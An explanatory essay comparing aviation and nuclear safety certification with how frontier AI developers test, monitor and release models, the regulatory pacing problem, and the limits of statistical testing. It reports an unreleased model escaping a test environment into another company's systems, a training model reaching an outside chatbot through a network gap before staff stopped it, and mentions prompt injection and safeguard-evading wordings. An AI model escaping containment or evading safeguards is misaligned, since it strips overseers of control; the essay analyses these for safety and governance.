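# Safety engineering, fast-moving AI development, and how regulators try to keep pace

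## How engineers and AI developers decide that a system may be released

Safety engineering deals with systems whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. Engineers call these safety-critical systems, and the usual examples are aircraft, nuclear reactors and pacemakers. Each of these industries has a settled routine for deciding whether a new product may go into use, and a public authority usually makes the final decision. The companies that build the most capable AI systems instead follow a routine taken from the software business. They release a product, watch how people use it and fix what goes wrong. Regulators have to deal with both routines, and AI changes faster than the law that governs it, which is known as the pacing problem.

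### An aircraft flight-control computer

The Airbus A320's elevator aileron computer (ELAC) controls pitch and roll. Engineers developing such a computer start by listing the ways it could hurt somebody. They use the term "hazard" for a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as an elevator moving without a command. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes how analysts take each function and ask what happens if it is lost, works incorrectly or activates without a command. Loss is often the mildest case, because a backup can take over more easily from a computer that stops sending commands than from one that keeps sending wrong ones.

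The analysts then grade each failure by its effects. In the United States they use the scale in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which runs from failures with no effect on safety to catastrophic ones, meaning two or more deaths and usually the loss of the aeroplane. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects it even once in the working lives of all aeroplanes of the type, and regulators have defined this likelihood with a number. Designers must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. So they duplicate computers, separate them so that a failure in one cannot disable another, add warnings for the crew and leave safety margins. The FAA considers that one of these techniques alone is seldom adequate.

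This work produces the safety requirements, but the safety analysis stops at some depth. For the software inside the computer, engineers write requirements and demand evidence that the code meets them, under a standard called DO-178. It sorts software into five levels by how bad a failure would be. In the 1992 version, the most critical software had to meet 66 objectives and the second-lowest level 28, and someone outside the development team had to check some of the objectives. The current version, from 2012, mostly adds supplements. Its central requirement is traceability, which means engineers must link every line of code to a requirement and test every requirement, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

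Software can match its written requirements and still fail because the requirements are wrong. Rushby concluded from incident reports that this explained essentially all failures of flight software, and that none came from programming errors.

Certification is formal approval, by a regulator or a body it recognises, that a product meets safety requirements. Early in the process, the authority settles which rules and special conditions apply, and the manufacturer proposes how it will show compliance. Reviews follow at set points while the software is still in development. In the United States, engineers employed by the manufacturer and approved by the FAA do much of the checking. Rushby grants that this looks like a conflict of interest, but the defence is that insiders know the system better and that the arrangement puts more people on the job. The FAA certifies only whole aircraft and engines,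 never a computer alone, because many dangerous situations arise from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems.

The next step is monitoring in service. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command. *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026), from the European regulator EASA, describes a brief and limited loss of altitude and an otherwise uneventful flight. *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025), an article by the law firm Clyde & Co, cites 15 reported injuries and a diversion to Tampa. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. According to EASA, which issued an emergency directive the same day, a software update had introduced the weakness. Operators had to replace or modify the computer before an affected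 aircraft could carry passengers again.

The alert covered around 6,000 aircraft. *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (ch-aviation, 2025) reports that the repair on newer aircraft was to undo the recent update, which took a few hours at most, while some older ones needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus (2025) counted fewer than 100 aircraft still to modify. The approval process had let a dangerous flaw through, and the order came four weeks after the event. But the order was mandatory, and operators dealt with nearly all the affected aircraft in three days.

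### A frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the best. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a neural network processes an enormous body of text and adjusts itself to predict what comes next. Nobody specifies beforehand everything the finished model should be able to do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the break with older engineering, since developers find out what the model can do after they have trained it. Analysts of a flight computer work from a list of its functions, but a frontier model's list can only be drawn up after training and is never complete.

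Further training makes the raw model useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score and is adjusted accordingly. Companies differ in what they do around and after this stage. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published one recent account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, in November 2026. A detailed summary in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

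During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an environment without internet access and monitors everything it produces. The company says it does this because it cannot yet rely on alignment alone, meaning training a model to behave as its developers intend, to prevent harm. It tightened these arrangements after an unreleased model got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026.

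Internal deployment means staff start using the model for real work. At OpenAI, the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, and the company treats this as a large change in risk. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round security restrictions, and replays records of past programming sessions to see how the new model would behave. It also installs the same filters the public version will have, which are meant to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company then uses what staff see in daily use to help decide on public release.

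Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They are of little use unless the developer has said beforehand which results would be cause for concern. Developers do this in a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. As the UK government described the idea in 2023, a company sets thresholds in advance, commits to specific measures at each, and is prepared to pause if those measures are not in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists features that recur across companies' policies, including a timetable for evaluations and an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model.

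In 2026, OpenAI suspected that its model Astra might have reached "Critical", the company's highest category for cyber capability, and concluded after more evaluations that it had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could still release Astra, but only after strengthening its safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside parties test the most capable models before release, but the process OpenAI describes does not require any outside authority to approve them.

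When the company releases the system to the public, it also publishes a system card, a report of its test results. The work after that resembles running any large online service. AI agents and human reviewers look for signs of misuse, including patterns that show up only across several accounts. The company may fix a problem by adding a filter or replacing the model with a retrained one, and most users never notice the change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists this monitoring among the sources for the company's risk assessments, along with lessons from models already in use.

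### Why each method made sense

Safety work should come before an aircraft carries passengers, because a crash can't be undone and a design fault found late may mean new parts for thousands of aircraft. Rushby adds that aviation suits extensive preparation because passenger aircraft resemble one another, large changes come 10 or 20 years apart, and a few experienced companies do most of the work. A standard based on lessons from past accidents therefore still fits the next product.

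Commercial software developed under different conditions. A web company can restore yesterday's version in minutes at almost no cost, and most bugs hurt nobody. Many faults also stay hidden until large numbers of people use the product in ways its makers did not plan for. This is especially true of language models. Lee and colleagues give the example of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the model in a text that it reads. Such weaknesses show up only in tests that resemble real use. A developer who insisted on listing every hazard before release would probably never release anything.

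The argument that a model is easy to withdraw holds for one on the developer's own servers. But once a company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anybody can keep a copy and the company can't recall it. Withdrawal also can't undo harm already done, and somebody has to notice the harm first. OpenAI says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but noticing a problem and deciding to act can take longer. On 20 September 2026, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network settings, the monitoring system needed up to 15 minutes to detect it, a person started looking three minutes after that, and staff stopped the job two and a half hours later, as 日本時事新聞 reports.

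In the A320 case, the quickest repair was also a return to older software, which makes the contrast less sharp. But somebody had to go to each aircraft to install that software.

### Three styles of safety regulation

A prescriptive rule specifies what must be done, such as fitting a certain part or running a certain test. Inspectors can check it easily, but it becomes outdated when the technology changes. The FAA still uses such rules where analysis doesn't work. For example, it could not define suitable scenarios for judging the failure of certain emergency evacuation equipment, so it accepts specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

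Goal-setting rules state the required result and let the company choose the method. Aircraft software regulation is mostly of this kind. DO-178 lists objectives, and a manufacturer may propose another method if it can show that the method serves the same intent. Rushby explains why this freedom is smaller than it looks. For the most critical software, engineers must write tests from the requirements and then measure how thoroughly those tests exercise the branches in the code. The rule is meant to make testing thorough, but it also forces engineers to write very detailed requirements and exposes leftover code that no requirement accounts for. Because the standard does not spell out these purposes, a company could substitute a cleverer test and lose the last two benefits without knowing it. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, gives the company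 still more freedom but requires it to make its reasoning explicit.

Under self-certification, a company declares that its product meets the official standard, puts it on sale and answers to the regulator afterwards. American car makers work this way. The government does not approve models in advance, but it tests cars already on sale and can order a recall.

An AI developer working under its own safety framework sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results, whereas carmakers that self-certify must meet a standard the government writes. Brundage and colleagues say AI companies are "checking their own homework" and point out that consumer products, company accounts and food all undergo stricter outside scrutiny. Outsiders also test AI systems, but developers can substantially influence when these testers work, what they examine and what they publish. Legislators have begun to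 intervene. The European Union's AI Act imposes obligations on developers whose models pass certain thresholds of computing power or capability (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*).

### Three professions that share a word

Much confusion in this area comes from people using the word "safety" for different jobs. Safety engineers study how whole systems, including their operators and surroundings, come to hurt people. Product developers at AI companies build models and the services around them, and safety is one of several things they have to deliver. AI safety researchers study whether models do what their developers intend, what dangerous abilities they have and how to keep them under control. Many of these researchers work at the same companies as the product developers, so they are easily mistaken for safety engineers. Their field grew mostly out of machine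 learning and worry about future, far more capable systems, with little contact with accident investigators.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology thinks the separation has done harm. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) argues that AI safety methods try to make a model's output more acceptable and reliable, while the history of safety engineering shows that more reliable software is not necessarily safer. Rushby's finding about flight software supports this, since code that does exactly what its specification requires can still endanger the aircraft. The article also says that software becomes unsafe when it is too complex for anyone to know what it should and should not do, and concludes that a "safe frontier model" is a contradiction in terms. Its claim that the real risks have nothing to do with capabilities has not held up well. The model that got into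 Hugging Face's systems could do so because it was good at breaking into computers.

Kierans and colleagues cite research in which standard hazard analyses from aviation and medical devices uncovered problems in machine-learning projects, though the analyses needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable. Lee and colleagues are more doubtful that engineers' methods can be transferred directly to AI. A supplier may change a model without telling the companies that build on it, so the system in use is no longer the one that passed the assessment. AI companies have meanwhile started to borrow from safety engineering. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and admitted how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

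Release practices vary within both safety engineering and AI development. Nuclear regulators typically assume that protection software contains faults and demand extensive random testing, whereas aviation regulators judge software mainly by how the manufacturer developed it. Rushby worried in 2011 that aircraft companies were sending software work to contractors with no tradition of safety culture. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the general public but restricts some of its strongest cyber-defence and life-science capabilities to vetted experts and researchers.

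## Speed: months for a model, years for a certificate or a law

Certifying a new type of aircraft in the United States can take five to nine years, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*. A changed version of an approved type typically takes three to five. The FAA spent about five years on the Boeing 737 MAX, which counted as a changed version of an older 737. In Europe, EASA's *Aircraft certification* gives a set period of five years for a large aircraft, with extensions if necessary.

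The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the owners needed another eleven to bring the first one into service. American law sets much shorter review periods for medical devices. A manufacturer must notify the Food and Drug Administration at least 90 days before selling a device that closely resembles one already on the market, and the agency has 180 days to decide on a high-risk device. These review periods can be paused while the company answers questions, and they don't include the clinical trials that come before an application. Standards also take years to write, and the committee that revised DO-178, the aircraft software standard, started in 2005 and needed about seven years.

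Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released four versions of its most capable model in seven months of 2026, or about one every ten weeks. It released Claude Mythos Preview to a few selected companies on 7 April. Mythos 5 followed in June, together with Fable 5, which is the same model with extra safeguards for the general public. Version 5.1 came next, and version 5.2 followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic also released a cheaper model, Opus 5, on 24 July and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September.

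| Product or document | What the period covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| New aircraft type, United States | Certification | 5–9 years |
| Changed aircraft type, United States | Certification | 3–5 years |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Application (January 2012) to certificate (March 2017) | 5 years 2 months |
| Large aircraft, European Union | Set period for certification, extendable | 5 years |
| Vogtle reactors 3 and 4 | Application (March 2008) to licence (February 2012) | 3 years 11 months |
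| High-risk medical device, United States | Statutory review, without pauses | 180 days |
| Device similar to one on sale, United States | Minimum notice before sale | 90 days |
| DO-178, current version | Work of the committee | About 7 years |
| Claude Mythos | Average gap between versions, April to November 2026 | About 10 weeks |

These periods measure different things. Certification overlaps with much of the design work, so an aircraft maker does not spend five years waiting with a finished product. Work on successive models can also overlap, so Anthropic does not build each one from nothing in ten weeks. The closest match for a new version of Mythos is probably a changed aircraft type, which takes roughly 15 to 25 times as long. The medical-device figures suggest that an official review need not be much slower than a model release if the manufacturer has already gathered the evidence.

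A long review also does not guarantee safety. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA thinks some of its own procedure is unnecessary. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* describes a plan to reduce the number of exemptions and special conditions the agency has to handle for each product. The FAA said this would maintain or increase safety, but did not specify which conditions it would drop. At the time, Boeing was struggling to certify three long-delayed aircraft, two of them further versions of the MAX.

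### Less time for testing

OpenAI's testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, according to the Financial Times. In April 2025 the newspaper reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, says these people also described less thorough tests and fewer resources. OpenAI was then preparing to release a model called o3 and faced new competition from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

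METR, one of the outside groups that tested o3, said it did so "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports. METR had the same difficulty with an earlier model, o1. Some of o1's failures came from set-up problems that METR could have fixed with more than the roughly ten days it had. Small changes to the scaffold raised the scores considerably, so METR could not confidently state the limits of the model's abilities.

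This matters most when the tests find nothing alarming. A tester who sees a model break into a computer knows it can do so, even on the first day, but a conclusion that it can't is only as good as the effort that went into making it try. For example, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that the company's safety advisory group decided neither model reached the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

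Models were released so often in 2026 that companies had little room to return to six months of testing. A six-month test of Fable 5 that began at its launch in June would still have been running in November, when Anthropic released version 5.2. Automation can make up for some of the lost time, because a company can run thousands of test tasks at once. But someone still has to find out why the model failed a task, which was the slow part with o1.

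### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

Release dates show how often a company releases models, but not how much better each one is. METR tried to measure that improvement at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the question for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic provided data on the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, the size of its staff and how they used AI, along with forecasts and the test scores of unreleased models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

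METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's observation that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

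The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. From October 2025, Anthropic's models rose on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate its recent rise, or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

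*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the scores of unreleased models show a change in the rate of progress, not just a single jump with Mythos. Outsiders could easily have missed this change, because Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the released models could argue for that one jump and an otherwise unchanged rate.

METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, by helping Anthropic's researchers, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers told METR of "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next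 year.

Doubling overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve through more compute and through better methods. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year and compute still does, better methods must contribute three units to double the total from two to four. Cotra allows for other starting proportions and settles on methods improving two to three times as fast as before.

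Finding better methods also takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes these matter about equally, which makes the pace of discovery proportional to the square root of the work. Making discoveries two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much work. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff have informally put their own speed-up at around twelve times, which fits, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. The result depends heavily on the starting figure. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the same calculation gives only about three times as much work, before adjusting for the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

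### What the public could not see

Readers can't check METR's conclusion because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was allowed to disclose that it had relied on the missing material, and it listed what it couldn't discuss. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

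Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with a private version of the same report that METR had read. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

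The number two matters because Anthropic's safety framework uses it in one of its thresholds. As Cotra summarises it, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

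### Too late or too early

The legal scholar Gary Marchant described the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). He said it arises because laws tend to be written as if what they regulate will not change, and because the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them have become slower. The European Union's AI Act is a recent example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it entered into force in August 2024.

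The acceleration METR found makes it harder for regulators to keep pace. If the doubled rate continued, a five-year review would span as much AI progress as ten years did before. A regulator who relied on published models and reports would also have recognised the acceleration later than the company did.

Faster lawmaking would not solve everything. As David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), a young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built their businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is hard. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads. Rules written then would have dealt with dust and missed most of the harm that cars later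 did.

Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer options they could correct later, where mistakes would show up early and be easy to fix. He did not conclude that regulators should give up or simply wait. His advice applies to regulations as well as technologies, and much of the current disagreement is about which would be harder to correct.

### When it pays to wait

Will Rinehart's *The Value of Waiting* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, argues that governments often do best to let regulation lag behind technology for a while. It draws on the financial concept of a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A mining company with a licence to dig can watch the price of copper before it spends anything. Rinehart argues that regulators can similarly act now or hold their authority in reserve until they know more. A rule passed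 today therefore has to be worth more than the flexibility it gives up.

Rinehart also argues that waiting would not leave AI unregulated. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also points to consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. Rinehart concedes that waiting has a drawback, since companies dislike legal uncertainty and often ask for a clear federal rule, but thinks badly designed state laws, passed in a hurry to provide that certainty, could leave everyone worse off.

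Rinehart gives no formula, but a simple one shows what the argument depends on. Let p be the chance that a proposed rule is mistaken, and R the cost of living with a mistaken rule or undoing it. Let H be the harm that a good rule would have prevented during the wait, and q the chance that waiting reveals whether the rule is good. If the regulator would otherwise adopt the rule anyway, waiting is better when

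q × p × R > (1 − p) × H

If a rule is as likely to be good as bad, and waiting is certain to show which it is, then waiting is better whenever a mistaken rule would do more harm than the delay. If waiting has only a one-in-five chance of settling the question, a mistaken rule would have to do more than five times as much harm as the delay. The case for waiting is therefore strong when harm from the delay is easy to see and repair, but it weakens quickly when that harm is hidden or permanent.

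The people on board noticed the A320 fault at once, and EASA could order repairs under powers it already had. Similarly, users complain about many failures of consumer chatbots, and the company can change the model the same week. For problems like these, a detailed rule written in advance would probably target the wrong fault.

Anthropic's acceleration was much harder to see. Outsiders learned of it because the company invited METR in, and they still don't have most of the evidence. Most of the existing powers on Rinehart's list concern products that people can buy, whereas the acceleration was happening inside the company. A regulator learns little by waiting if it has no right to inspect what is happening. Some harms are also permanent, such as deaths or the misuse of a model whose weights are already public. For these, H can be so large that even a small chance of it outweighs the drawbacks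 of a clumsy rule.

On existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, Rinehart writes that "detection is more important than prevention". Detection has to come first if nobody knows what to prevent. But it helps only if the warning leaves enough time to act, and nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. The remark also supports some early legislation, because regulators cannot count on detecting anything if companies decide what outsiders may see. A duty to report test results is fairly easy to repeal if it proves useless, so R is small. An approval system with its own agency and an industry of consultants is much harder to dismantle, so the argument for waiting is stronger there.

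The option to act later is also worth less if acting takes years. A legislature that waits for proof and then takes three years to pass a law must also count the harm done in those years. At the pace of 2026, Anthropic would release about fifteen more versions of its top model in that time. Lawmakers can shorten the delay by giving an agency powers before they know exactly how it should use them. Some proposals would instead slow developers with mandatory waiting periods.

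## Evidence: what testing can and cannot show

A waiting period helps only if developers can learn something during it. The obvious use of the time is to run more tests, but simple arithmetic shows that even a long series of clean tests does little to prove that a system is safe.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the occasions when somebody uses it, and one failure does not make another more or less likely. Its chance of getting through a single trial is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see n clean trials can rule out any p so large that this result would have been a fluke. By convention they draw the line at a 5% chance, which gives 95% confidence. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies

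(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 100 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, by what statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials alone can't show that. The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use, that nobody changes the system and that the testers notice every failure.

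Regulators limit each type of catastrophic failure in an aircraft to one per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this figure comes from an overall goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each can have only a hundredth of that total. Under the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion test hours without such a failure to demonstrate that an aircraft meets the limit. That would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of continuous flight, or a thousand aircraft about 340 years.

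The target is not excessive, however. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a system that only just meets the target has about a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

Cars have a much looser benchmark. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death, even through bad luck, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and measuring the death rate to within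 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are far more common, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough for a similar claim about injuries.

A chatbot is easier to test because each trial takes seconds. Suppose testers pick 10,000 requests at random from real traffic and the model handles all of them safely. Its failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, so a hypothetical service with a billion requests a day could have up to 300,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one a day, testers would need 3 billion tests without a failure, and someone would have to judge every answer. Companies often use another model as the judge. If that model misses a random half of the failures, the limit on the failure rate doubles, to 6 in 10,000 in the first example.

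Littlewood and Strigini also considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run without failure for a time T. For this observer, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of getting through another 1,000 and about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through the next billion. An observer can be more confident only if they had good reasons to trust the program before the test began.

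### Why repairs do not close the gap

Developers fix the cause of each failure and carry on testing, which usually makes the product better, but more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a military-style command and control system. By the 40th failure, the engineers had tested for 22 times as long as the average gap they could then expect between failures, and by the 130th, for 70 times as long. Improvement slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

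Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long engineers would have to test a program before it was reliable enough for a flight computer. They used the failure records of six experimental programs and assumed that each program would continue to improve at the same rate. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach that standard would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

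A repair can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one, so strictly the count of clean trials starts again after every repair. Engineers can carry over some confidence if they can show that the change was small and affected nothing else. This is much harder to show after retraining a neural network, because one round of training can alter millions of numbers.

Faster testing helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli found that a system that makes one decision a day could meet the aviation target after about 16 months of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so faster testing would save little time. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that cheap computers had made far more simulated testing possible. The main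 doubt then is whether the simulation is realistic and the program that checks the answers is correct.

### Evidence from the design

Since tests can't demonstrate such low failure rates, engineers also rely on evidence about how they built the system. They trace code to requirements to help find forgotten functions, and measure how much of the code the tests run to help find untested branches, but neither method produces a failure rate.

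Redundancy seems to offer a way to achieve very low failure rates. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the computer uses the majority result. If the versions fail independently, at least two will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. Engineers make this kind of calculation for hardware, where separate boxes with separate power supplies are unlikely to break at the same moment.

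Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so programmers working separately can get the same ones wrong.

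Three versions are still usually better than one, but the only way to work out how much better is to observe them fail together. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. Engineers could test them for a hundred years and probably never see a joint failure. If they concluded that the versions failed independently, they would think the system was about 300 times safer than it was.

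A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, including inputs that no tester would try. Johnson and Butler stress in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system for them. But a proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. The flight software failures that Rushby studied came from such mistakes in the requirements. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was counting how often supposedly proved properties turned out to be false.

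A manufacturer can also point to its record. If ten products built by the same method have all met their target, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next will do so is 11 in 12. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance that it will not, which is far higher than one in a billion. The estimate also holds only if the new product resembles the old ones. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing used this argument for a new 737 MAX subsystem because it had already worked well in a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and the result was two fatal crashes.

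Even all this evidence together does not demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours. The committee behind DO-178 recognised this and set no numerical target for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased its position, rather unkindly, as saying that the rules demand a very low failure rate, nobody can prove it, and so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Some engineers instead concluded from the same mathematics that certifying software without a number was right all along, because nobody can measure it. The FAA still treats numerical analysis as a supplement to engineering judgement.

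Another solution is to rely less on the software. Guidance for British nuclear plants in the early 1990s barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, they could demonstrate that failure rate with 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible. Any further safety had to come from separate equipment. This may be the engineers' most useful idea for AI, because it works even if nobody understands the program. OpenAI does something similar when it keeps research models off the internet, but it then needs evidence that the barrier works, as the gap in its network settings showed in September 2026.

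### What changes with a neural network

Most design evidence starts from a specification, but nobody can write down the correct answer to every request a language model may receive. Lee and colleagues observe that evaluators often have no agreed right answer to compare with. Evaluators instead use a substitute, such as expert opinion, or ask only whether the new system is worse than the one it replaces, even though the older system may never have passed any safety assessment.

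Even a narrow model can do well at the wrong task. Kroll and colleagues cite one that helped decide which American patients should receive extra care. Its developers measured how ill people were by their past medical costs. Black patients had far lower costs than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias, but testing how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed this problem.

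Engineers also can't easily establish a language model's safety by checking its parts, because they can't assign each ability to a particular piece of the network. Test coverage is informative for ordinary software because each branch in the code represents a decision that a programmer wrote. But a language model puts every request through much the same calculations, so a few requests can exercise nearly all of its code while testing only a tiny part of what it can do. Running several models side by side would probably help less than it seems to, since models trained on similar text are likely to share some weaknesses, as the 27 programs did.

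People also use a chatbot for almost anything. A failure rate applies to a particular pattern of use, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one setting and predict how reliable it would be in another. While a flight computer's designers know roughly what it will have to deal with, a chatbot's developers can't know what people will ask next year, in what language, or with which other programs attached. A test set drawn from last year's requests may therefore no longer represent how people use the chatbot.

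Deliberate attacks also undermine the arithmetic. Aircraft analysts consider gusts, ice, lightning and birds, but the FAA's definition of an external event excludes sabotage. The rule of three likewise assumes that failures occur at random. If one wording in a billion gets past a model's safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker searches for that wording and, once they find it, can use it every time and share it. Companies therefore employ testers to try to break the safeguards, but if the testers fail, nobody can convert that result into a failure rate.

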